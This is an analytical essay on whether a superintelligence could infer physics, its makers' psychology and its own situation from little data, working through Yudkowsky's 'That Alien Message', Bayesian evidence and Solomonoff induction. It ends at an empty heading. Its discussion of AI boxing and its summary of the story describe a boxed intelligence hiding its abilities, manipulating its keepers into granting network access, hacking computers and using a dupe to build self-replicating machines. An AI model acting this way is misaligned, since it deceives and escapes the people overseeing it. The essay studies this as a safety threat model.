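# Whether a superintelligence could deduce and exploit its environment from very little data

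## What is the claim, and what ideas does it rest on?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that reasons far better than the best humans in nearly every field. No such system exists, so arguments about what one could do rest on theory, thought experiments and the behaviour of much weaker machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, has since 2008 been the best-known proponent of the view that a superintelligence could discover the laws of physics from far less data than human physicists, who needed centuries of measurement. Most people would guess that any other mind would need a comparable amount.

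The claim is that a superintelligence could use a handful of observations to work out the physics of its world, the psychology of the people who built it and the nature of its own hardware, and could then act on those conclusions quickly, without a long programme of experiments.

The claim's usual source is Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), part story and part essay, in which a civilisation of gifted humans decodes a signal hidden in flickering stars. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He allows that it might still rate Newton's mechanics as more likely, but general relativity would be among the theories it was seriously considering. A short summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost for discussion, has a milder version,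 in which a large team of human physicists and cryptographers gets something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two. The blogger titotal, who examined the apple passage at length in 2023, reads it as part of a general point about how powerful superintelligences could be. These claims differ in strength, and evidence for a mild one does little to support the strong one.

### Four claims in one

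It helps to take the claim apart into four pieces:

- A system could infer the laws of physics from sparse data.
- It could infer the psychology of its makers.
- It could infer its own hardware and situation, such as what sort of machine it runs on and whether somebody is testing it.
- It could exploit all of this without long experiment.

Any of these could be true while the others are false. A film of a falling rock might be enough to determine the rate of fall and still carry no trace of whoever held the camera, since any species with a camera could have made the same film. Yudkowsky accepts that an observation gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation. Real footage usually does carry some trace of its makers, though. A webcam's frame rate and colour channels, for example, suit human eyes. Knowing the laws of physics would not be enough to identify the computer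 a program is running on, because very different chips can run the same program with the same results. And a program could find a fault in its memory chips by trial and error without knowing why apples fall.

The parts of the claim about physics, psychology and hardware concern knowledge, whereas exploitation requires action. A system could know chemistry thoroughly and still need a laboratory, materials and weeks to make a drug. It could also talk a guard into opening a door without knowing any physics, as human con artists do. I would therefore expect a reasonable person to hold quite different views on deduction and exploitation.

 

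### Why the claim matters for safety

A boxed AI is one that its makers keep on isolated hardware with few channels to the outside world. For more protection, they can also limit the information it receives, so that it never learns enough to be dangerous. If the claim is right, neither measure protects them much.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the starvation idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to a chapter summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, his example was an AI that could process only facts about peptide chemistry. Bostrom thought this safeguard was uncertain. A dataset that looks narrow to its compilers may contain circumstantial facts that a more intelligent system could piece together, or may bear on other fields in ways that nobody has yet understood. A sufficiently intelligent system might also work out a lot by pure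 reflection, with hardly any data. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, says that a strong AI may infer much from little apparent access to information, and lists Yudkowsky's story as related fiction.

The worry applies most strongly when the builder tries to contain a system by removing whatever looks revealing from its data. The builder has to judge what could be inferred from the data, and by assumption the system is better at this than the builder. The worry applies less strongly to limits on what the system can do. If a system can only light a green lamp or a red one, it can influence its keepers only through those lamps, even if it has deduced everything about them.

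The argument fits current language models poorly because pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, uses a huge amount of human text. Most of what would be useful for a model to know about human psychology is somewhere in that text. For these models, the open question is how much they could add to that knowledge from a few more observations.

### Hypotheses, priors and bits of evidence

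Suppose someone has stolen a painting from a country house, and a detective knows the thief is one of eight people. "The cook did it" is one of eight hypotheses. Before seeing any clues, the detective has no reason to favour any of them, so each gets a probability of 1/8. This starting probability is the prior.

Suppose we learn that the thief was left-handed. Four of the eight suspects are left-handed, so each of those four now has a probability of 1/4. We then learn that the thief was tall, which leaves two suspects at 1/2 each, and that the thief owned a dog, which leaves one. Each answer ruled out half of the remaining probability, and an observation that does this provides one bit of evidence. Three bits are enough to identify one of eight equally likely suspects because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Ten bits can identify one possibility among 1,024, and 33 can identify any one person alive, since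 2^33 is about 8.6 billion. Much of the intuitive appeal of Yudkowsky's position comes from this arithmetic, because a webcam frame holds millions of bits and repeated halving quickly eliminates possibilities.

A question does not always halve the possibilities. If the detective first asks "Was it the cook?", there is one chance in eight of a yes, which would end the case and give three bits. There are seven chances in eight of a no, which would rule out only the cook and give about 0.19 bits. The average is roughly 0.54 bits, about half as much as asking about left-handedness. The limit that Yudkowsky gives in *That Alien Message* therefore applies to the expected result. One more bit of data cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability, though a lucky answer may remove more.

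Clues are also seldom certain. Go back to eight suspects at 1/8 each, and let the report of left-handedness come from a witness who is right three times out of four. Bayesian updating means re-weighting each hypothesis by how strongly it predicted what the detective observed. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

The numerator in Bayes' theorem is 3/4 × 1/8, or 3/32, for each left-handed suspect and 1/4 × 1/8, or 1/32, for each right-handed suspect. The eight numerators add up to 16/32, which is P(E), and dividing by it gives each left-hander a probability of 3/16 and each right-hander 1/16. The testimony rules no one out. Testimony of this quality provides, on average, a little under a fifth of a bit of information.

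So far the detective has been a newcomer. Give the same case to a colleague who has worked in the district for years and knows that in half of such thefts the culprit was whoever held the key. The cook holds the only key. The colleague therefore starts with the cook at 1/2 and the other seven at 1/14 each. Both detectives hear, from a reliable source this time, that the thief was left-handed and tall, and the cook is one of the two suspects who are both:

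| | Newcomer's probability for the cook | Colleague's probability for the cook |
|---|---|---|
| Before any clue | 12.5% | 50% |
| Thief was left-handed | 25% | 70% |
| Thief was also tall | 50% | 87.5% |

Both detectives followed the same rule on the same clues, so the colleague's apparent advantage comes from knowing about the earlier thefts, not from better reasoning. That knowledge can also do harm. If the other tall left-hander is guilty, the colleague gives the true hypothesis only 12.5% at this stage, while the newcomer gives it 50%. If the thief was a ninth person who climbed in through a window, both detectives will end up accusing somebody innocent, because no clue can raise the probability of a hypothesis that is not on the list. That is why Yudkowsky's apple passage is about inventing general relativity. Getting the right theory onto the list is a large part of the work, and the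 arithmetic of bits doesn't count it.

### Sample efficiency and what a learner brings with it

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each observation or trial. The colleague is more sample-efficient than the newcomer if we count only the data since the day of the theft, but may have used far more data if we count a whole career. Both ways of counting are valid, but people who use different ones will misunderstand each other, and this explains much of the dispute over Yudkowsky's claim.

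A learner that started with no expectations would never learn anything. Suppose it treats every possible sequence of events as equally likely, and then sees a hundred apples fall. Only two sequences of 101 events match what it has seen, one in which the next apple falls and one in which it does not. These are still equally likely, so the learner puts the chance of another fall at one half, as it did before seeing any apples. To learn, it must consider some sequences more likely beforehand, such as those that follow a simple rule.

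People who describe a learner as starting from nothing usually mean that it has a general preference for simple explanations but no specific knowledge of this world. The purest example is Solomonoff induction, an ideal, uncomputable predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and favours those with short programs. Yudkowsky uses it as his standard when he writes that Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. At the other extreme is a learner that starts with extensive knowledge of mathematics, physics and biology, and needs new data only to choose among theories it already has.

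Yudkowsky argues that a mind could work out much of the background knowledge it needs by thinking. He points out that Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein had a use for it, and says that mathematicians who had never seen an accelerating ball would still have invented calculus. This is a serious argument, since proving a theorem doesn't require observing the world.

The objection is that Riemann's example cannot show what a mind without his history would think of. He had long experience of the world, a brain that evolved among solid objects, and an education that rested on two thousand years of surveying and astronomy. An AI's designers might build in the equivalent by choosing an architecture or a store of mathematics that suits our universe. The system would then be drawing on data its designers had gathered, and its conclusions would come only partly from the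 video of the apple. The objection may offer little reassurance about safety, because a real boxed AI would have human designers and would probably inherit a good deal from them. It matters much more to the literal claim about three frames of video.

### Older versions of the idea

The idea that a great enough intellect could infer the whole from a part is much older than computers. Its most famous precursor appears in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), which grew out of a 1795 lecture by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence with unlimited powers of analysis that knew every force in nature and the position of every being at one instant. He wrote that nothing would be uncertain to this intelligence and that it could see both the past and the future. Because Laplace assumed complete information, his example does not support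 the idea that a little information is enough.

Laplace's remarks on astronomy come closer to the claim. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single object and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Three appearances were enough, but Halley already had Newton's theory of gravitation. Laplace also warned about long chains of reasoning. If twenty witnesses pass a story along, each reliable nine times in ten, the chance that it arrives intact is less than one in eight. The same is true of twenty deductions in a row, each equally reliable, unless the reasoner can check some of them against new evidence.

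Sherlock Holmes, whom Arthur Conan Doyle introduced in 1887, is nearer to the modern claim. In a magazine article, Holmes maintains that a logician could infer the possibility of an Atlantic or a Niagara from a drop of water, without having heard of either. He claims only the possibility, much as Yudkowsky claims only that a superintelligence would reach general relativity as a hypothesis. In practice, Holmes relies on what he already knows. He infers from Watson's tanned face, pale wrists and stiff left arm that Watson has been in Afghanistan, which works only because he knows where British army doctors had lately been getting wounded. When Watson asks how he can solve cases without leaving his room, Holmes credits "a lot of special knowledge", and says that anyone who has the details of a thousand crimes at hand should be able to unravel the next one.

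## What does the 2008 story about an alien message say?

Yudkowsky posted *That Alien Message* on 22 May 2008. The humans in it stand for a boxed AI, and the aliens who contact them stand for the AI's human builders. He doesn't reveal this until late in the story, and several early readers said in the comments that they hadn't guessed it. The changing stars represent the cable into the box, and each batch of changes represents one frame of video. As far as the humans can tell, their universe is a program running on an alien computer.

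The humans in the story are clever but not superintelligent. Gene selection has raised their average IQ to 140 on today's scale, so one person in a thousand has a mind like Einstein's, instead of one in a million, and schools teach calculus in sixth grade. When a commenter asked whether the people of Earth were collectively the AI, another replied that they were only a fraction as smart and quick as an early AI would be.

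### The first grid

One night, some of the stars begin to change in brightness, one every 1.005 seconds, with timing that looks regular only from Earth. Each star brightens or dims by a factor of exactly 256, so the changes form a binary sequence. Within a minute or so, analysts know that the sequence is repetitive. They split it into groups of 32 and find that the first two groups differ in only 7 places, whereas two groups of coin flips would differ in about 16.

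After nearly five hours, at the 16,385th bit, the sequence starts roughly repeating itself. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the bits seem to form rows of 512 groups, each 32 bits long. Each group resembles the ones beside and above it, as neighbouring points in a picture do. Each group splits into four 8-bit numbers, which look like four colours, whereas human eyes have receptors for three.

The flickering stops after 256 rows. One grid is therefore 32 × 512 × 256 = 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, and takes about 49 days to arrive.

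The grid differs from an ordinary picture in two ways. Neighbours in a row resemble each other more than neighbours in a column, and the "colours" affect which cells help to predict which others, unlike mere surface colours. After years of work, two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, three of whose dimensions behave differently from the other two (hence "3+2"). In the other, the grid is a cellular automaton, an array of cells that changes step by step under a fixed local rule, but nobody can find a rule that produces anything meaningful.

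A complicated enough model can fit any data its makers have already seen, so the humans occasionally test their theories by showing a group of brilliant students only the first 32 rows and asking them to predict the other 224. The students rediscover both theories from that eighth of the grid, about 65 kilobytes, and never find a better one.

### What the second and third grids add

Ten years later the signal from the stars resumes. The first 128 bits, or four cells, arrive in about two minutes and are enough to decide between the theories. They fit small movements of objects in the 3+2-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any of the automata. People had spent the ten years working out a list of theories that included the right one, but choosing between two theories that make clearly different predictions takes very little data.

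The physicists next look for the laws by which the objects move. A single grid shows only where the objects are. With two grids, the difference between an object's positions, x₂ − x₁, gives its velocity. A third gives its acceleration, which is the change in that difference, x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁. Laws of force are mostly laws about acceleration, so the physicists revise their equations heavily after the third grid. The fourth adds little, because the rate at which acceleration changes does not matter in this physics, and the fifth, sixth and seventh look much as predicted. By the end of the third grid the humans have received 12,582,912 bits, or 1.6 megabytes, slightly more than a 3.5-inch floppy disk could hold.

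### From "rock" to the machines

After thousands of years of frames, the humans notice that some of the objects are using tentacles to move other objects and make signs. The aliens are trying to teach them the word "rock". The humans decide that the aliens aren't very bright. Evolutionary psychologists ask how such slow-witted creatures could have built a technological civilisation, and conclude that the aliens reproduce asexually and occasionally swap genes and brain content. From there they begin to model how the aliens think and work out how to persuade them to open the box. They also plan to act stupid, so that the aliens won't realise their mistake.

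A million years go by before the aliens explain how to send a reply. Most of humanity spends the wait frozen while nine geniuses run the planet. The humans then take thirty minutes of alien time to learn the aliens' psychology and persuade them to grant internet access, and five more to work out the network protocols. They break into some computers, read a handful of the aliens' physics papers, and learn more from them than the aliens had.

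They then spend a century or so on the aliens' version of protein folding, the problem of predicting a molecule's shape from its sequence, and design machines in simulation. They send disguised orders to laboratories that make such molecules. Finally they find a dupe, give him a plausible story and the equivalent of a million dollars, and tell him to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build a second generation, which builds a third. Yudkowsky ends the story there, three alien days after the conversation began, and doesn't say what happens to the aliens, except that they never suspected anything.

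### How fast the humans think

Those three days last half a billion years for the humans, so the humans think about 60 billion times faster than the aliens (three days is about 1/122 of a year, and 500 million × 122 is about 61 billion). At that rate, the ten years between grids last about five thousandths of a second for the aliens, so their camera must take around 190 frames a second. The humans have about 3.5 million years to choose their words during the thirty minutes of persuasion.

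A later commenter called the speed difference completely unrealistic and warned readers not to change their beliefs because of a work of fiction. The exact ratio matters less to the story than one might think. The table shows how long the main pieces of thinking would take in the keepers' time at two much lower speeds.

| Work in the story | Time for the humans | Ratio of 60 billion | Ratio of a million | Ratio of a thousand |
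|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying one grid | 10 years | 0.005 seconds | 5 minutes | nearly 4 days |
| First to seventh grid | 70 years | 0.04 seconds | 37 minutes | 26 days |
| Protein folding | 100 years | 0.05 seconds | 53 minutes | 37 days |

A civilisation only a thousand times faster than its keepers could still have a good theory of their physics within a month, as long as somebody stored the frames and left it running. It would lose its secrecy, though, because a month gives the keepers time to notice how heavily their machine is computing. It would also need to be a whole civilisation of geniuses running at that speed, which may be as hard to achieve as the speed itself.

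Acting on knowledge still takes time in the story, even though thinking takes almost none. Persuasion and network access take thirty-five minutes of the three days. Yudkowsky doesn't itemise the rest, but it has to include the laboratory work, the post and the mixing of the vials, which all happen at the aliens' pace, so most of the three days probably goes on waiting for physical processes.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about the apple

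The remark about the apple comes in commentary after the seventh grid. Yudkowsky writes that the superintelligence would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis", "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" beside Newtonian mechanics, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration", by "the third frame of a falling apple". That frame corresponds to the third grid, the earliest point at which anyone could work out an acceleration. He adds that the system "might guess it from the first frame" if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Some people retell the passage as "a superintelligence would deduce general relativity from three frames", which wrongly presents a candidate theory as a conclusion.

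The strength of the careful version is hard to judge because it depends on what counts as "direct consideration". Solomonoff induction includes any computable version of general relativity among its hypotheses before the first frame arrives. The claim is therefore informative only if the superintelligence gives the theory enough probability to be worth examining, and Yudkowsky gives no figure.

Yudkowsky had argued the day before, in *Einstein's Speed*, that even to think of the right theory among the enormous number of possible ones, Einstein must already have had most of the evidence needed to be nearly sure of it. If that is right, a system that seriously considers general relativity after three frames must also have most of the evidence it needs to know the theory is true. The frames can supply some of that evidence. As for the rest, Yudkowsky argues that mathematics is available to anyone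 who thinks long enough and that the physics of our universe is, in an absolute sense, not very complicated.

*Einstein's Speed* also makes the apple claim harder to defend. In Yudkowsky's account, Einstein had almost no measurements except an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which he used only as a check at the end. He asked what the other known laws of physics had in common and looked for a law of gravity with the same character. A system watching an apple through a webcam would have to find those laws too, or something that could replace them, before it could reason as Einstein did.

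People who quote the story tend to leave out the essay's warning about reasoning from scanty evidence. Yudkowsky points out that such reasoning looks more reliable than it is because history remembers whoever got to the truth first. He tells readers never to forget the famous cases in which armchair reasoning failed, and to collect all the evidence they can unless experiments are too costly or dangerous.

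The story belongs to a run of posts on this theme. The May 2008 archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong, lists *Faster Than Science* on 20 May and *Einstein's Speed* on 21 May. In *My Childhood Role Model*, posted on 23 May, Yudkowsky complains that people picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line with a mouse, a chimp, the idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. In *Einstein's Superpowers*, a week later, he objects to people talking about Einstein as if he had magical powers. His message throughout is that Einstein was a very good human reasoner and that human reasoners are nowhere near the top of the scale.

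The story has remained more popular than Yudkowsky's other posts from the same month. It has 407 points in the GreaterWrong archive, more than three times the score of any of the others. The writer Alicorn expanded the idea into a longer story, *Starwink*, in 2020. An animated version of the original appeared in September 2024. Arthur Frost adapted the script and Yudkowsky reviewed it.

### "There is a theoretical limit"

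Yudkowsky agrees with people who tell him that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. Besides the limits on what one more bit can rule out and on what data can reveal about uncorrelated quantities, he notes that a repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version.

The rule about repetition means that the 1.6 megabytes can be compressed. If every group of 32 bits differed from its neighbour as little as the first two do, with the differences falling at random, a programmer could use that similarity alone to shrink the grids by about a quarter. Anyone who understood the picture could shrink them much further.

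He replies that when people hear something has a bound, they assume the bound must be of a familiar size. A supernova's power is bounded too, he says, but he wouldn't try to shield himself from one with a flame-retardant suit. He thinks the humans in the story, despite their success, extract far less from the same bits than Solomonoff induction could.

This is a good argument that finite data can support far-reaching conclusions, but it gives no reason to expect that a real machine would get near the limit. Yudkowsky himself would like to say that nobody, not even a Bayesian superintelligence, will ever come remotely close to using its sensory data efficiently. He doesn't assert this because he doesn't trust his own ability to set limits on such a mind, but he would bet money on it, "just not at very extreme odds". He thinks the gap between the best human scientists and the theoretical limit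 is enormous, and that a superintelligence would be somewhere inside it, well beyond us.

### What the story takes for granted

The story makes it easy to picture how a lot of thought could make up for a lack of data. It can't show that this would work, because Yudkowsky chose to make the students' equations predict the next grid correctly. Another reader, replying to the commenter who had warned against learning from fiction, said that such a story is valuable because it stops people treating their own incredulity as evidence. That is a reasonable defence, but it gives the story a fairly limited purpose.

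Some of what makes the decoding go well has little to do with intelligence:

- The humans start with everything they know. They have geometry in any number of dimensions, statistics, cryptography and the theory of evolution, and they have lived for thousands of years in a physical world of their own.
- They have ten years for each frame, and almost all of the planet's brainpower goes into the problem at the start.
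- The data are unusually clean. Every change is by exactly the same factor and the numbers arrive row by row, with no encryption and little sign of compression. An ordinary webcam adds noise and usually throws away detail to save space.
- The aliens want the humans to understand them. They give lessons and explain how to reply.
- The humans keep to one secret plan for half a billion years without anyone giving it away.

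The physics papers matter even more. Before they get network access, the humans know some mechanics, a little about alien minds, and only part of the aliens' physics. They solve protein folding and build their machines only after reading about the aliens' experiments. The early part of the story is about learning from a few frames of video, but the escape depends on a whole civilisation's research, so the ending does not support the claim about sparse data.

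This may not be much comfort for AI safety. One 2008 commenter agreed that the humans were drawing on thousands of years of science and not just the grids. But he argued that an AI with even read-only access to the internet would also have all of our accumulated knowledge, not just a few webcam frames.

### The first objections

Will Pearson asked for a proof of concept. He suggested showing a picture of bent grass or three frames of a falling ball to an existing design for a general problem-solver, either one that searches through programs with a preference for simple ones or a cut-down version of an ideal reasoning agent. He would be surprised if it produced anything like modern physics. If it did, he would stop work on that AI until somebody had worked out how to make it friendly. He thought that, by Yudkowsky's reasoning, general relativity should be the most probable theory, which is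 more than Yudkowsky had claimed.

The reply was that this evidence would be dangerous to get, because if an AI is good enough to pass the test, either its makers have already solved friendliness or humanity is doomed. That may be true of a system that passes, but it doesn't explain why nobody should test weak systems that would probably fail. A follow-up commenter made this point, arguing that a proof of concept didn't need a full AI and that limited versions of Solomonoff induction could show how powerful the method was. The commenter also asked, a little sarcastically, whether people should stop experimenting with the search programs that already existed. Pearson's request was fair, and nobody in the thread really answered it.

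A commenter called Caledonian attacked the comparison between the humans and the AI. He wrote that humans can analyse the signal because they take in far richer data than anything the aliens send. He argued that Einstein had a functioning mind because he was born into a world full of experience that his brain could organise itself around. A copy of that mind in a very fast computer, shown one frame every ten years, would go mad and die. Another reader expressed the same worry more mildly, saying that the humans only have to modify the physics of their own world until it fits the pictures, which doesn't show how a system without a world of its own would manage.

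Caledonian's point about madness seems specific to human brains, but the point about experience is strong. Yudkowsky's argument that a mind could work out its background knowledge by thinking may hold in principle, but the story can't illustrate it, because everyone in it already has experience of a world.

The example of the falling rock comes from the same thread, where one commenter doubted that an AI could work out human psychology from such a film. Another, Marcello, listed what the film might reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the structure of the camera and the colours its makers can see. The doubter granted most of this but replied that the film would still be consistent with a wide range of psychologies, so an AI would learn little from it about how to manipulate the makers. Years later another reader added that low resolution might hide the effect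 of the air, and that a camera that stores only red, green and blue values discards most of the spectrum.

The humans in the story believe that the aliens' physics allows far more powerful computers than their own does. A later commenter objected that, if so, the humans couldn't solve the aliens' protein folding, because the real molecules might be doing more computation than any machine in the simulated world could reproduce. Someone replied that the aliens' proteins needn't use the extra power. Neither side could settle the question, but a boxed system may have to predict a world that can do more computation than its own computer.

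### The novel in which decoding fails

One reader wrote that halfway through the story he thought he was reading a synopsis of *His Master's Voice*, a 1968 novel by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. Another noted that humanity's attempt to read the stars ends very differently in the novel. In Lem's book, the American government gathers leading scientists at a secret, well-funded site in the Nevada desert to decode a neutrino signal from space. The narrator, a mathematician called Peter Hogarth, proves a property of the signal's overall form, and others use a fragment of it to make a strange jelly-like substance. But nobody learns what the message means, and by the end they aren't certain that it is a message. Hogarth suspects that he and his colleagues have mostly been reading their own assumptions into it.

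Lem decided how his story would end just as Yudkowsky did, so the novel is no better as evidence. But Lem's scientists have a year or so and nobody teaches them a first word, while Yudkowsky's humans have millennia. Their signal also repeats the same pattern, so they can never test a theory on the next frame. Yudkowsky's humans could, and they dropped one of their two theories about two minutes after the second grid arrived.

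## How much can any reasoner learn from a given amount of data?

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky accepts that each bit of evidence can, on average, rule out at most half of the remaining hypotheses. Suppose there are a billion equally likely hypotheses, one of which is true. Thirty halvings reduce a billion to about one, so even a perfect reasoner needs about 30 bits of evidence to identify the true one. A weaker reasoner, who rules out only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each bit, needs about 72 bits, because 0.75 multiplied by itself 72 times is about one in a billion.

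The gap between a good reasoner and a perfect one is therefore a factor of about 2.4, not a difference in kind. If a competent scientist can settle a question with 72 yes-or-no observations, a superintelligence should not expect to settle it with fewer than 30. The gap grows quickly, though, as the weaker reasoner gets worse:

| Share of the remaining hypotheses removed at each step | Steps from a billion to one | Compared with a perfect reasoner |
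|---|---|---|
| A half | 30 | the same |
| A quarter | 72 | 2.4 times as many |
| A tenth | 197 | 6.6 times |
| A hundredth | 2,062 | 69 times |
| A millionth | about 21 million | about 700,000 times |

Yudkowsky in effect puts human beings near the bottom of this table. An uncompressed frame from a modest webcam (640 × 480 pixels at 24 bits each) holds 7.4 million bits, and a person who glances at it and notices a falling apple has used very few of them. A sceptic can point to the top of the table, because experimenters try to choose questions whose possible answers divide the remaining theories about equally. Where they succeed, a greater mind could manage with only slightly less data. I think both are right, because people waste most of what they see but little of the result of a well-designed experiment.

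The evidence required grows slowly with the number of hypotheses. A billion hypotheses need 30 bits, and squaring that number to a billion billion only doubles the requirement to 60 bits. A googol hypotheses (a one followed by a hundred zeros) need 333 bits, or about 42 characters of plain text.

In an earlier post, *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that picking the true hypothesis out of 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence. A test that a false theory passes one time in a million provides about 20 bits and would still leave around a hundred candidates. His claim that Einstein needed most of the evidence just to think of the theory rests on this arithmetic. One commenter replied that most theorists believe in their theories and are wrong, so Einstein may simply have been lucky. If a thousand physicists each back a different one of a thousand theories, one of which is true,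 one of them will be right with no evidence at all, and that person will be the one in the textbooks. The winner's luck is equivalent to ten bits of evidence, but no single reasoner can count on being that lucky.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

The billion hypotheses were listed in advance and given equal probabilities. Ray Solomonoff, who founded the mathematical theory of complexity that this section draws on, devised a way to assign a starting probability to every world a computer could simulate.

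Solomonoff induction treats strings of 0s and 1s as programs for a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million and a 30-bit program about one in a billion. No program may be the opening part of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one. To predict the next bit of data, the ideal reasoner runs all the programs, discards those whose output disagrees with the data so far, and averages the predictions of the rest according to their weights. As Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), this combines Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits with Ockham's preference for simple ones.

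How fast this reasoner learns depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source of the data. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a thousand 9s in a row, which one short line of code can print, with a thousand random digits, which a program must store almost in full. K is perhaps a couple of hundred bits for the 9s and about 3,300 bits for the random digits.

Suppose first that the source involves no chance and that K is 10,000. The true program starts with a weight of 2^−10,000, and the weights of all the programs sum to at most 1. Whenever the reasoner predicts the next bit wrongly, at least half of the remaining weight was on programs that are now ruled out. The true program is never ruled out, so the total weight can't fall below 2^−10,000, which means it can halve at most 10,000 times. The reasoner therefore makes at most 10,000 mistakes, however long the data run.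 *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states the general result that K limits the number of errors for any source of this kind.

Most real sources involve some chance, and for these the theorem deals in probabilities. At each step, take the probability that the reasoner gives to the next bit being a 1, subtract the true probability, and square the difference. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives the limit on the sum of these squares, averaged over everything the source might produce:

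total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

With K at 10,000 the limit is 0.3466 × 10,000, or about 3,466. An error of one half adds a quarter to the sum, so on average the reasoner can be off by that much on at most about 13,900 bits. It can be off by a tenth or more on at most about 347,000 bits, less than a twentieth of the bits in one webcam frame. These limits hold even for an endless stream of data, and the reasoner needs to know beforehand only that a computer could simulate the source. Hutter shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that no other reasonable prior does much better.

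The theorem is a strong argument for Yudkowsky's side, but it is weaker than it seems because it doesn't specify when the errors will occur. A source can be simple for a long time and then change, and the reasoner will make new errors after the change. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes the theorem as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity, and three frames of video are not a long sequence in this sense unless K is small.

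A reasoner can also predict well without knowing the underlying law. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3. If the evidence makes 1/3 twice as likely as 2/3, the best theory is 1/3, but the best forecast for the next toss is the weighted average, a 4/9 chance of heads. A Solomonoff reasoner averages over programs in the same way, so it can predict well while its weight is still spread over many programs, none of which a physicist would recognise as a theory.

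### Why most of the bits teach little

The simplest way for a large file to contain little information is to repeat itself. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a source that forever shows the same complicated picture, which takes about a million bits to describe. At first, the reasoner may make up to about a million errors. After it has seen the picture once, the limit on future errors drops almost to zero, because a program that already has the picture needs only an instruction to repeat it. A thousand more frames would add billions of bits to the file but teach the reasoner nothing more about the picture. Successive frames of real video are nearly as repetitive, so raising the frame rate adds many bits but little new information.

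Compression removes repetition, but some of what remains is useless. Vitányi and Li divide the shortest description of any data into a model of its regularities and a remainder of meaningless randomness. The flicker of a camera sensor is part of the remainder. A frame of television static hardly compresses at all, yet a reasoner can learn almost nothing from it.

Data can also be unrelated to the thing sought. A one-time pad encrypts a letter stored as bits by flipping or keeping each bit according to a separate coin toss, with the tosses kept secret. Seeing the encrypted version doesn't change the probability of any possible letter of that length, so even unlimited computing power can't recover the original. Real data are seldom completely unrelated to the thing sought.

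A very weak correlation provides little information. A clue that is right 50.1% of the time carries about three millionths of a bit, so a reasoner needs about 350,000 such independent clues to gain one bit. If every bit in a webcam frame were an independent clue of this quality, the frame would yield about 21 bits. The actual yield would be lower because neighbouring points in a picture are far from independent.

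Underdetermination occurs when several hypotheses fit the data equally well. For example, gravity might always work as it does now, or it might work this way until some day in the 2300s and then stop. No number of observations before that day would change the odds between these two hypotheses. A reasoner can still prefer the first, because the second needs extra code for the exception and, if gravity could stop on any day in a thousand years, about 18 more bits for the date.

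The same preference for simplicity rules out the hypothesis that stores the data and prints them back, which fits perfectly but needs a program about as long as the data. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with the astronomers who kept the Earth at the centre by adding circles to the planets' orbits until the theory fitted. It is sensible to bet on the simpler hypothesis, but its simplicity isn't evidence that it is true. If the more complicated hypothesis is true, the reasoner will go on believing the simpler, wrong one for as long as the two make the same predictions.

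### The length of the bridge rules

The K in the error bound covers the whole source of the data, of which a law of physics is only part. A program containing only Newton's law of gravity will not print a video file. It also needs bridge rules, the part of a hypothesis that describes how the laws of a world produce the particular data received. For a film of a falling apple, these include the planet's size, the apple's height and shape, the light, the camera's position, lens and frame rate, and the code that turns colours into numbers. The equations might take a few hundred or a few thousand bits, and the rest could easily take a hundred times as many.

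This can lead an ideal reasoner away from the right law. Vitányi and Li describe a principle that approximates Solomonoff's reasoning under fairly general conditions. Under this principle, a reasoner chooses the hypothesis that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data described with its help. In an example with invented numbers, a crude hypothesis describes a patch of colour moving down a grid, with no planet and no camera. It takes 20,000 bits, plus 3,000 bits per frame to correct its errors. A physical hypothesis takes 200,000 bits, plus only 1,000 per frame.

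After three frames the crude hypothesis takes 29,000 bits in total and the physical one 203,000, so the reasoner heavily favours the patch of colour. The totals become equal at 90 frames, or three seconds of ordinary video, and after that the physical hypothesis has the lower total by a growing margin. Different numbers would move the crossover a long way in either direction. But the example shows that the physical explanation takes many more bits to state, and the data must be varied enough for its better predictions to make up the difference. A longer film of the same apple lying on the ground might never be varied enough.

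People who defend Yudkowsky's claim can reply that the fixed overhead is small compared with a video file and arises only once, since a description of the camera helps with every later frame. This reply is reasonable for a long, varied film but weak for a short one.

Prior knowledge changes the calculation much more. If the reasoner already has descriptions of cameras, planets and fruit that shorten the physical hypothesis from 200,000 bits to 10,000, it will prefer that hypothesis from the first frame. An AI that has learned from human text would be in this position.

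### The choice of programming language

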